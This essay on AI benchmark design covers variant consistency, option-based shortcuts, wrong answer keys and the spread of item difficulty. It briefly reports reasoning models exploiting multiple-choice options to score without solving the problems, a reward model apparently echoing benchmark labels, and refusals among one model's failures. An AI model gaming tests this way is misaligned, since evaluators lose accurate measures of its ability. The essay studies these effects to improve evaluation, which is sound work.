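Near-copies of a test item add little to a measure of how able a system is, but they help show whether it can solve the same kind of problem every time. That matters to anyone who plans to use the system without checking each answer. GSM-Symbolic, a well-known early example, is a 2024 benchmark by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues that varies the names and numbers in school-level maths word problems. A model should do equally well on every version of a problem if it has understood the problem rather than memorised a particular wording.

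Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) took the idea further in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. A variant may rename people, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture. The correct answer can change, but the skill tested and the difficulty are supposed to stay the same. The questions are meant to be easy for people. One picture question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

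The Google researchers started from social-media posts about elementary mistakes by AI models and wrote new questions on similar skills. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they filtered the variants similarly with seven models. Four people then answered each original using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The researchers kept a family (an original and its variants) only if at least three of the four people solved the original, which reduced 315 families to 251. A check for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys removed another 115. To keep developers from training on the benchmark, the researchers published only 28 families and kept the other 108 private.

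Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in a row. If a model got c of its six answers to a question right, its chance of passing four tries drawn from those six is the number of ways to choose four from c, divided by the 15 ways to choose four from six. One wrong answer in six reduces this chance to one third, and three wrong answers reduce it to zero. They then multiplied the chances for the four questions to get the family's score.

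| Model (Kelly and colleagues) | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

All 18 models in the main comparison scored between 98.5% and 100% when only one of 16 tries had to be right. The researchers conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and more often fail to use it consistently. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when every try must be right. Some of Claude's failures are refusals. Counting those and its few other missing answers as correct would raise its score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

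Letting models reason for longer helped much more with maths and following procedures than with vision. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for 16 correct tries rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on families about maths and following procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision families. Mistakes in seeing, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, account for about 73% of all the models' wrong answers.

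Some of the drop from the first column of the table to the second occurs because small chances of error add up over 16 tries. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, its 97.8% on single tries would give a family score of about 70%. Its actual score is 92.4% because its errors are concentrated on a few questions. It gets 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so it gets very few right only some of the time. For this model, an unreliable family almost always contains a variant that it consistently gets wrong.

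Among the 12 best models, results on variants within a family correlated at only 0.09 to 0.20. With four questions in each family, this gives a design effect of 1.27 to 1.6, so the 544 questions carry as much information as 340 to 428 independent ones. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models made a mistake, it missed just one question, so failing one variant was a poor guide to failing the others.

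One explanation is that a model's skill is patchy, so a trivial change can make it fail. Another is that some variants are harder than they look, and Kelly and colleagues' results give this some support. In 122 of the families, at least two of the 18 models failed, and in 83 of these a single question accounted for half or more of the wrong answers. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions had 11 wrong answers between them. That variant had passed the researchers' check for consistent logic and a clear answer. When models from different companies fail the same variant, it probably has some feature that makes it harder for all of them. The selection procedure would have made such features more common, because it kept only variants that at least one model had failed.

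Kelly and colleagues correctly account for the repetition by resampling whole families of questions, rather than single questions, when they calculate margins of error. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4% therefore has a margin of 4.3 points either way, about what one would expect from a test with 136 independent items.

The benchmark has no equivalent score for people. The four people who answered each original question were right 90.8% of the time on the families that made it into the benchmark, below the best models' accuracy on a single try. If a person with that accuracy made mistakes at random, they would get all four questions in a family right 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not give people the variants or ask them the same question twice, so we don't know whether people are more consistent than the models on these tasks.

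## Concise items: keeping out what the test is not meant to measure

A confound can lower or raise a score. It can make an item harder for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when someone understands every rule in a matrix but mistakes one shade of grey for another. It can also make an item easier by letting people reach the answer without relying on the construct. For example, if the correct option on an exam is usually the longest, a student can do well by picking the longest option.

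Concise stimuli mainly keep test-takers from failing for reasons unrelated to the construct. Every unnecessary shape, shade or sentence is something they can misread. Barrett and colleagues left out easily confused greys for this reason when they tested people. Concise stimuli do less to prevent shortcuts, which usually come from a regularity in how the designer built the items. Even very plain items can have such a regularity. RAVEN's items show only a few simple shapes, yet for years the solution could be found from the answer options alone.

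### How RAVEN's options revealed the answer

RAVEN's generator makes each wrong option by changing one attribute of the correct answer. If the correct answer is one medium-sized black square, the eight options might be:

| Option | Shape | Size | Shade | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square | large | black | one |
| 2 | circle | medium | black | one |
| 3 | square | medium | white | one |
| 4 | square | medium | black | two |
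| 5 | square | medium | black | one |
| 6 | triangle | medium | black | one |
| 7 | square | medium | grey | one |
| 8 | square | small | black | one |

Six of the eight options are squares, six are medium-sized, six are black and seven show a single figure. Only option 5 has the most common value of every attribute, and it is the correct answer, so a test-taker can find it without looking at the grid.

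Yang and Kunda explain that the design was meant to make the wrong options as confusing as possible for someone reasoning about the grid. A person who misses the rule for shade can't choose between options 3, 5 and 7, so only someone who has found all the rules can be sure of the answer. But making every wrong option closely resemble the correct one also makes the correct one the most similar to the other options overall.

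Testers can look for this kind of leak with a *context-blind test*, in which they show the test-taker the options without the question and check whether it scores above chance. Hu et al. and Benny et al. separately reported the problem in RAVEN in 2021. Networks trained on the options alone scored from about 70% to over 90%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, and some did better without the grid than with it.

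A high blind score means that a high ordinary score on RAVEN is not good evidence that the network found any rules, though the network may not rely on the shortcut when it can also see the grid.

### Two repairs

Both teams kept RAVEN's grids and replaced the options. For *Impartial-RAVEN*, Hu and colleagues pick three attributes at random, choose one alternative value for each, and use all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. For example, the options might combine square or circle, medium or large, and black or white. Each value appears in exactly four options, so counting values doesn't reveal the answer. However, the options differ in only three attributes, while a RAVEN item has four rules, so a solver can always ignore at least one rule.

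Designers of human tests had already used this layout. IMak, a program that Blum and Holling released in 2018 to generate matrix items, builds the options for its three-rule items the same way. It also adds "no correct answer" and "I don't know" to encourage people to work out the solution instead of eliminating options.

Benny and colleagues' version, *RAVEN-FAIR*, starts each answer set with only the correct answer. The generator copies a randomly chosen option from the set, changes one attribute and adds the result to the set, repeating this until there are eight options. Many wrong options are therefore variants of other wrong options, so the correct one is not reliably the most similar to the rest.

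Two networks trained without the grid scored below 20% on the repaired sets. Yang and Kunda consider a score slightly above 12.5% acceptable, because wrong options must resemble the right one to be tempting, and this resemblance always helps a guesser a little.

RAVEN-FAIR may still leak the answer, because the correct option is in the set from the beginning and has the most chances to be copied. Two options are linked if the generator made one directly from the other. The first copy comes from the correct answer, the second comes from it with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. The correct answer has 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7, or about 2.6, links on average, while the wrong options average 1.6. Linked options differ in a single attribute, so a guesser can see many of these links, and picking the option with the most links should beat chance.

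This is a weak clue on any one item, but it adds up over thousands of items. Yang and Kunda therefore describe RAVEN-FAIR as valid for a single item but not for the dataset as a whole. They argue this from the structure of the options and do not report an experiment. A person who takes 60 items without being told the right answers would have little chance of spotting the pattern, while a network that trains on a large set with the answers attached has a much better chance.

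### Options that give away the answer in language-model benchmarks

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran a context-blind test on language model benchmarks. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it had not trained on.

| Benchmark (Chandak and colleagues) | Chance | Accuracy without the question |
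|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2, common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag, a corrected part of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% |

Several of these benchmarks were built to improve on older ones. MMLU-Pro used a language model to write extra wrong options, raising the number of options from four to ten. This lowered the score from random guessing but made the right option easier to tell from the others, probably because machine-written options have a recognisable style. TruthfulQA cut the number of options to two after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out often worked. GoldenSwag selected items on which a model did poorly when asked to guess from the options, but training a classifier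 uncovered other regularities.

Researchers disagree about whether all this counts as a shortcut. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) describe a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question correctly. In the second case, it has used much of the knowledge the item was meant to test.

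To separate the two cases, Balepur and colleagues asked three models to answer from the options alone and to guess the question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models answered correctly but guessed the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%.

This is a useful correction, but it probably goes too far. The explanation a model writes may not describe how it chose its answer. Balepur and colleagues also tested models that had no special training on the options, so their method would miss the statistical patterns that Chandak and colleagues' classifier learned. A trained classifier's blind score is best read as the amount of information in the options, and Balepur and colleagues' figure as a rough estimate of how much of that information an ordinary model uses in an objectionable way.

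In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave 27 language models questions from 15 benchmarks in several formats. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to produce their own answer. Adding the benefit of random guessing to the score without options did not close the gap for most models.

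In only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, Raman and colleagues saw the model reach nearly the right answer by itself and then pick the closest option, which would be a harmless reason for the difference. Strict grading of the free answers probably explains some of the other cases, since a correct answer in an unexpected form could count as wrong.

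They also tried IMak's idea of a "none of the above" option, which replaced the correct answer in a quarter of four-option questions. With the question hidden, reasoning models' lead over other models shrank from 12.6 to 5.3 points. Having models reason before they saw the options worked better for models that don't reason by default than for reasoning models, which started reasoning again once they saw the options.

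The most thorough fix is to remove the multiple-choice options. Chandak and colleagues propose *answer matching*, in which the tested model writes its own answer and a second model compares it with the reference answer. They tested this on competition mathematics, where a program can check written answers exactly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, a small matching model's agreement with the program was 0.97, while that of multiple-choice results was only 0.26. In most of the multiple-choice disagreements, the tested model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer unaided.

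Answer matching works only for questions that make sense without their answer choices, which excludes many that begin "Which of the following". When Raman and colleagues filtered MMLU-Pro for a similar purpose, 7,130 of 12,032 items remained. The new test therefore covers somewhat different material as well as using a different format.

### Length, order and wording

A confound such as option length can raise or lower a model's score. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) reports how scores on MMLU changed when either the right or the wrong options were made longer. GPT-4o's score rose from 85.2% to 89.7% when the right option was longer and fell to 83.3% when a wrong one was. The score of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a much smaller model, rose from 60.3% to 89.0% in the first case and fell to 36.3% in the second. The questions were the same throughout, so a large part of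 the small model's score depended on length.

The order of the options matters too. Raman and colleagues cite work from 2024 that moved the options around and found that models favour certain positions. Balepur and colleagues cite several studies in which small changes to a question's language changed models' answers. The method of recording an answer can also make a difference, since the letter a model ranks as most likely is not always the one it gives in a full reply.

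Shuffling the options for each item stops a preference for one position from consistently helping any model, although the preference still adds noise. Wording is harder to control because there is no complete list of ways to phrase a question, but a tester can use several phrasings and report the spread of scores.

### Wrong answer keys

An item with a wrong answer key penalises test-takers for answering correctly. The effect is largest for the best models. If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake scores 95%, and one that scores 96% must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key. Near the top of the ranking, differences between models may depend mostly on the faulty items.

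This has happened with GSM8K. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid, though the annotations used in the paper marked 88 of 997, or nearly 9%. In a comparison of models, DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score to the second-highest after other researchers revised the benchmark.

Checking thousands of items by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors first look for suspicious patterns in the answers. Truong and colleagues start from an assumption behind every leaderboard, that a model's total score sums up its ability. They prove that if the total captures everything about ability, the answers must follow the one-parameter IRT model. Stronger AI models should then do better on every item, and any two items should be positively correlated. Experts then review items that break this pattern,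 such as those that strong models tend to miss and weak models tend to get right.

Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the items the method flagged were faulty. It can also flag good items if a benchmark mixes unrelated abilities, because a model that is strong in one may be weak in another.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a four-parameter model to look for wrong keys more directly:

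P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the minimum chance of a correct answer and d is the maximum, the chance for a test-taker of unlimited ability. On a sound item, d should be close to 1. The method fits each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. In the second version, the chance of matching the answer key falls from c towards zero as ability rises, as it would if the key were wrong and more capable models gave the right answer more often. If the second version fits better, the item is suspect.

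They applied this to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models, and flagged 874 items. About 81% of the flagged items had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding debatable ones, 95% had wrong keys.

Many of the errors came from mechanical labelling rules. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Others came from older benchmarks, whose answer keys later developers had copied without checking. A third group of items had no single best answer, such as a geometry problem where both responses correctly give 37° and differ only in layout.

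The 95% figure needs some caution. Nobody could check 20,000 items by hand, so Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to weigh the judgements of several strong models on each key. Their method also flags items where strong models disagree with the key, so the check is not independent. A tempting wrong option can produce the same pattern if weak models guess at random and strong models all choose it. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not as a correction.

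Wrong keys are also useful, because a model that has seen the benchmark's labels may reproduce them, while one that has only learned the subject should usually disagree with them. Land and Bikel tested six reward models, which developers use to score other models' responses during training. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other five. It may have trained on the benchmark's data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

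### Badly written items and the trouble with fixing them

An item can have a correct key and still be badly written. Balepur and colleagues used language models to check up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for multiple-choice questions, such as avoiding vague terms and making every wrong option plausible. In seven of the benchmarks, over 90% of the items appeared to break at least two rules. The models were only moderately good at checking, however. One of the best agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, and labeling every item flawless would have given 74% agreement.

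Averaged over the benchmarks, ten language models got 75% of the items with two or more errors right and 84% of the others. Removing the flawed items moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth, a bigger change in the ranking than removing the same number of items at random usually caused. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) points out that this does not show bad writing was responsible, because the remaining items may also cover different topics or be easier. A better test would repair each flawed item and compare the same models' results on both versions.

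However, repairs are difficult to get right. Balepur and colleagues estimate that 22% of MMLU-Pro items have a "wrong" option that is correct, compared with 10% of MMLU items. For example, one item asks how much an element's atomic number changes. Its answer is "zero", but the machine-written wrong options include "does not change". When the researchers asked three language models to rewrite flawed TruthfulQA items, the share with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had new errors.

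### What audits of response patterns can miss

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) notes that wrong keys and irrelevant demands usually make an item fit poorly with the rest of the test. Statistical methods can find such items, but a confound that runs through every item doesn't cause this poor fit. A network that picks the most common values in RAVEN would get nearly every item right, and one that doesn't would get many wrong. The items would therefore correlate well with each other and with the total score, and the test would look reliable. Only a check that removes the question, like the context-blind test, would reveal the problem.

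A confound is easier to see when it affects some groups of items more than others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a 2026 position paper, examines a set of simple deduction problems from the benchmark bAbI. In one, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must say what Emily is afraid of. A statistical analysis of many models' answers sorted the items into three groups. One group contained all the items whose answer was "sheep", another nearly all those whose answer was "wolf", and the third nearly all the rest. If the benchmark measured only deduction, the groups should have been unrelated to which animal was the answer. Models seem to differ in which animals they tend to name as frightening, and this affects their scores.

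An average score is not enough for this kind of analysis. The position paper therefore proposes that anyone who publishes benchmark results should also release, in a standard format, the text of each item, the test conditions, each model's response and the score for that response. The paper's own repository, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

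One objection to publishing items is that they could more easily end up in training data. The paper replies that developers could use the releases to filter known items out, and that benchmark owners could delay publication or restrict access. Land and Bikel's method for finding wrong answer keys needs only a table of which model got which item right, so the owner of a private benchmark could simply publish that table and keep the questions secret.

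The other objection is that sharing responses takes extra work. Evaluators already produce the responses when they run a benchmark, so most of the extra work is converting and storing them, and a common format reduces it. Maintaining a shared archive would still take ongoing effort from many groups.

### When clutter belongs in the test

Real requests to an AI system are often long and badly written, with details that turn out not to matter. A benchmark of clean, short questions may therefore be a poor measure of how well a system will handle them. If the construct is the ability to answer real requests, it includes finding the relevant facts in a messy email thread, and removing the mess would cause what the testing Standards call construct underrepresentation. Similarly, mistakes in seeing, which cause most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, would be a confound in a test of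 pure reasoning but not in a test of everyday competence.

Balepur and colleagues answer that if handling noisy input is part of the task, designers should add the noise systematically. This seems right, because accidental errors are unlikely to match the ones users make, and they affect items arbitrarily. A designer could write a clean and a messy version of each item. The score on the clean versions would measure the underlying ability, and the difference between the two scores would measure how much of it the system loses in realistic conditions.

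Realism is a reason to include long questions, but a poor reason to include answer options. In one collection of real chatbot conversations that Raman and colleagues cite, only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions.

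## Difficulty: how items should be spread from easy to hard

The remaining requirement is that a test's items run evenly from easy to hard. Raven built his Standard test, published in 1938, around this idea. It has five sets of twelve items, lettered A to E, and the items get harder within each set and from one set to the next. Yang and Kunda compare it to a ladder. The first items show a single picture with a piece missing, and almost everyone can see which piece fits. Then the pattern starts to change across and down the picture, which prompts the test-taker to look for relations. The next items are grids of two rows and two columns, and the last are grids of three rows and three columns, where the relations become more abstract and two can apply at once. The larger grids start with easy items, so test-takers don't face a new format and a hard problem at the same time.

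If items get harder in small, even steps, a person who can't solve one item probably won't solve the ones after it. The point where they start to fail is then a measure of their ability.

The Standard test measured people at both ends of the ability range poorly, so two more versions came out in 1947. The Coloured version, mainly for children under 11, keeps sets A and B and puts twelve new items of intermediate difficulty between them. The Advanced version grew out of a 1943 draft for the British War Office Selection Boards, which needed to tell strong candidates apart. In 1962, a revision dropped twelve of the 48 items in its main set that did not help spread the scores.

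Scores on many intelligence tests then rose for decades, and the Standard test stopped separating the most able people. In 1998, 60 years after Raven's original test, a revision called Standard Progressive Matrices Plus kept sets A and B and replaced moderately difficult items in the other three sets with harder ones.

### How much information an item gives

An answer is most useful when the tester can't predict it. IRT expresses this as *information*, which for the two-parameter model is:

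information = a² × P × (1 − P)

Here a is the item's discrimination and P is the chance that a person of a given ability solves it. The signal is the rate at which P rises with ability, a × P × (1 − P), and the noise is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer, P × (1 − P). Squaring the signal and dividing by the noise gives a² × P × (1 − P). This is largest when P is one half, so an item gives the most information about people whose ability equals its difficulty.

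If the items are locally independent, the test's information is the sum of the items' information, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of that sum. The table compares two nine-item tests whose items all have a discrimination of 1. One is a *peaked test*, with every item at difficulty 0. The other has one item at each whole-number difficulty from −4 to 4.

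| Ability | Information, peaked | Information, even | Expected score, peaked | Expected score, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.97 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

At ability 0, the peaked test gives more than twice as much information as the evenly spread test, with a standard error of 0.67 units against 1.01. At ability 3, the evenly spread test is more precise, with a standard error of 1.10 against 1.57. A designer would need 18 items at difficulty 0 to measure a person of ability 3 as precisely as the nine evenly spread items do.

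On the even test, each extra unit of ability adds roughly one correct answer to the expected score over most of the range, which is why Raven could think of his test as a ruler. On the peaked test, going from an ability of 0 to 1 adds about two correct answers, but going from 3 to 4 adds about a quarter of one, so people who differ a lot in ability can get almost the same score.

### When a peaked test is better

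The two tests are about equally precise at an ability of 2. If abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 95% of people are within two units of the average, so the peaked test measures nearly everyone more precisely. The evenly spread test is more precise only for the few people near the ends.

According to Frederic Lord's *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test* (1952), a test with items of varying difficulty discriminates less well at any one ability level than a test with all its items aimed at that level. In a companion paper, *The Relation of the Reliability of Multiple-Choice Tests…* (1952), Lord calculated the reliability of hypothetical tests whose items varied in difficulty to different degrees. Reliability was highest when difficulty varied least and people got slightly more items right than the midpoint between guessing and a perfect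 score. With eight answer options, that midpoint is about 56%.

*The Relationship Between Item Difficulty and Test Validity and Reliability* compared two kinds of item sets using 1,600 first-year students at 12 American colleges. Sets of medium-difficulty items again gave more reliable scores, but they were not significantly better at predicting the students' grades, which was the purpose of the test. The average correlation with grades for all sets was 0.50.

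When researchers build a short benchmark by choosing the items with the best statistics, they tend to raise its reliability but narrow the range of abilities it can measure.

A peaked test makes most sense when the tester has a single decision to make, such as whether to admit an applicant. Lord (1953), in *Optimum Level of Item Difficulty*, notes general agreement that the best items for this are those that people exactly on the dividing line have a 50% chance of solving, if there are no answer options to guess from. He also warns against the common mistake of trying to select the top 10% with items that 10% of applicants can solve. Such items would be much too hard. If applicants' abilities follow a bell curve, the dividing line for the top 10% is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. About a quarter of all applicants would solve an item of that difficulty, assuming a discrimination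 of 1, because many people below the line also succeed some of the time. The same reasoning applies when a developer wants to know whether a model has reached a fixed level of ability before releasing it.

For tests with a wider purpose, Wright and Douglas's *Best Test Design and Self-Tailored Testing* gives practical rules based on the designer's best guess about the people to be tested. If their abilities roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation below about 1.2 units, then by Wright and Douglas's formulas average precision is highest when every item has the same difficulty. For a wider group, difficulty should vary. With a standard deviation of 1.5, for example, the best test with evenly spaced items covers about 4 units. Their simple rule is to centre the items on the group's average and spread them over four times its standard deviation, which is rarely less than 90% as efficient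 as the best design.

Wright and Douglas also considered tests whose difficulties follow a bell curve. These did about equally well for groups whose abilities follow a bell curve, but worse when the designer knew only the limits of the range. Wright and Douglas compared such a test to a yardstick with its marks bunched in the middle.

The precision the designer wants then determines the test's length. If every item is within two units of a person's ability, a standard error of 0.5 units takes between 16 and 36 items, which is a normal length for a human test. Benchmark builders face a wider range of ability, because the same test may have to score a small model that runs on a phone, a leading commercial model and dozens of partly trained versions of each. An even spread of difficulty is therefore much easier to justify for a benchmark than for a test given to an ordinary group of adults.

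### How evenly benchmarks are spread

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, checked how evenly 25 benchmarks spread their items across difficulty levels. They note that a benchmark score is an average, so the number of items at each difficulty acts as a weight. Suppose two models do equally well on the easier half of the difficulty scale, and one is 20 points better on the harder half. Their overall scores will differ by 10 points if the benchmark's items are split equally between the two halves, but by only 4 if 80% of the items are in the easier half.

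They use two measures, and for both they first rescale each benchmark's item difficulties so that the easiest item is at 0 and the hardest is at 1.

The *mismatch* is the average distance that items would have to move to match a target spread. Take five items with difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. If the target is an even spread, they should be at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so the mismatch is 0.2.

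The *maximum gap* is the longest stretch of the scale without an item. In the same example, it is 0.6, the distance between the items at 0.4 and 1.

Sun and colleagues prove that if the difference between two models changes by at most L for each unit of difficulty, a benchmark can distort their overall difference by at most L times the mismatch. For example, if one model's lead grows steadily from zero on the easiest items to 30 points on the hardest, a mismatch of 0.10 can change the overall difference by at most 3 points. A benchmark ranks two models correctly whenever their true difference under the target spread is larger than L times the mismatch.

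The target spread should depend on what the benchmark is for. A company that mostly handles easy requests has good reason to use mostly easy items. Sun and colleagues prove that an even spread is the safest choice for a tester who has no such information. Suppose one model is better than another by a certain amount, averaged over the whole scale, but nobody knows at which difficulties. A benchmark with a perfectly even spread measures the full average difference wherever the advantage lies. Any other spread gives some part of the scale too little weight, and if the advantage is there, the benchmark understates it.

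Sun and colleagues argue for an even spread as a cautious choice when nothing is known, and do not claim that it is always best. Whether a spread is even also depends on how the tester measures difficulty, and the theorem doesn't show which scale to use. Items with IRT difficulties of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced on that scale, but a model of ability 0 would solve them 50%, 27%, 12% and 5% of the time, so its success rate would not fall in equal steps.

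### How Sun and colleagues estimated difficulty

For 21 of the benchmarks, the researchers ran 12 language models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters. To choose the models, they divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers, picked one model at random from each, and added one more from the top and one from the bottom. Each model tried every item between 4 and 32 times. For the other four benchmarks, which test agents on longer tasks, they used published results for 15 to 66 commercial models. They then fitted the one-parameter IRT model, with an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice items.

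Twelve test-takers would be very few for a human test. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the precision of item estimates depends mainly on the number of independent test-takers, and that asking the same model again may reduce noise but doesn't add another test-taker. To get more information from each model, the paper suggests recording the probability the model assigns to the correct option, where available, instead of only whether it answered correctly.

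Sun and colleagues checked their difficulty estimates by recalculating them with each of the 12 models left out in turn. The new estimates correlated with the original ones at 0.97 or more on average for every benchmark, and never below 0.91. This shows that no single model determined the results. It is weaker evidence that 12 different models would give similar estimates, because any two of these estimates were based on at least ten of the same models.

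Spreading items evenly from easy to hard also assumes that they have much the same order of difficulty for every system. *Zipbench* (2026) supports this assumption for language models: on each of four benchmarks, a single ordering of items fitted the results of 20 models. Sun and colleagues' data support it less clearly. Models did better on the harder of two items than on the easier one in about 6% of cases on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, but in 29% of cases on a set of deduction problems about the order of five objects. Some of these reversals are due to chance, because most models tried each item only a few times.

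### Results for 25 benchmarks

Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, which Sun and colleagues treat as large. Eight had a maximum gap of at least 0.10. The table shows a selection.

| Benchmark (Sun and colleagues) | Items | Mismatch | Maximum gap | Five largest gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, science questions | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
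| HumanEval, programming | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.263 |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.127 |
| AIME24, contest mathematics | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| AMC23, contest mathematics | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.539 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, reproducing research | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.363 |

Uneven weighting and large gaps mostly affect different benchmarks. Nine of the ten benchmarks with a large mismatch have at least 272 items and no large gap. Six of the eight with a large gap have 50 items or fewer. Only HumanEval has both problems. Adding thousands of items has therefore not made benchmarks even, and the most even one, CORE-Bench Hard, has only 45.

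Some of the gaps are about as large as chance would produce in a short test. Thirty difficulties scattered at random would leave a largest gap of about 0.13 on average, and the three AIME sets, each with 30 problems from an American mathematics contest, have largest gaps of 0.12 to 0.18. Chance is a less likely explanation for HumanEval's largest gap, because 164 random difficulties would leave one of only about 0.03. Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the typical benchmark's largest gap was almost four times what chance would produce. They add that a small benchmark still has a gap even when its size explains it.

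A gap in difficulty between a benchmark's items can provably hide progress during training. If a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, the benchmark may have no item in that range, and then no number of repetitions will reveal the improvement. If the range is wider than the largest gap, at least one item must fall inside it, and enough repetitions will detect the change.

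This is a worst case, and it looks unlikely under the IRT model used to estimate difficulty. In that model, higher ability raises the chance of success at every difficulty, most of all where the chance was about one half. An AI model that improved on items at 0.5 would therefore also improve somewhat on items at 0.4 and 0.6. Real training can depart from this pattern, for instance when a model learns one technique that only certain problems need. Sun and colleagues did not show a training run in which a gap hid progress.

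They tested whether a more even spread changes rankings by removing items from the crowded parts of each scale in eight mathematics benchmarks. They then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. The average correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895. Minerva-Math, which rose from 0.601 to 0.790, accounts for more than half of the improvement. The correlation did not change on three of the benchmarks, so an uneven spread often does little harm to rankings of models of very different ability.

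### Filling the gaps

Sun and colleagues also offer a method for adding items where a benchmark has none, called BenchFill. It aims for the middle of the largest gap, since an item there shortens the gap most, and works in rounds:

1. The program picks the four existing items closest to the target difficulty.
2. A language model rewrites each into four new variants. Its instructions include the target difficulty and up to 16 nearby items with their difficulties as examples.
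3. A second language model checks that each variant's answer is correct.
4. The original 12 models attempt the variants, and the program estimates each variant's difficulty from their results, keeping the models' abilities fixed at their earlier values.
5. The new items join the pool of examples, so the next round can start from items closer to the target.

The search ends when a variant is within 0.01 of the target, or after eight rounds. At least three human experts then check the chosen item.

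Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps in difficulty by 21% to 39%. The average reduction was 32.7%, close to the 35.1% that perfectly placed items would have achieved. Rewriting randomly chosen items, with the same number of attempts, reduced the combined length by 17.5%. The researchers also lengthened four contest sets from 30 or 40 problems to between 50 and 80.

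The method reliably produces items of a chosen difficulty, but by trial and error. One round on a contest set can require 16 variants, 12 models and 32 attempts by each model at each variant, or 6,144 answers. Designers could avoid collecting most of these answers if they could predict difficulty from an item's design, as Embretson's method aims to do.

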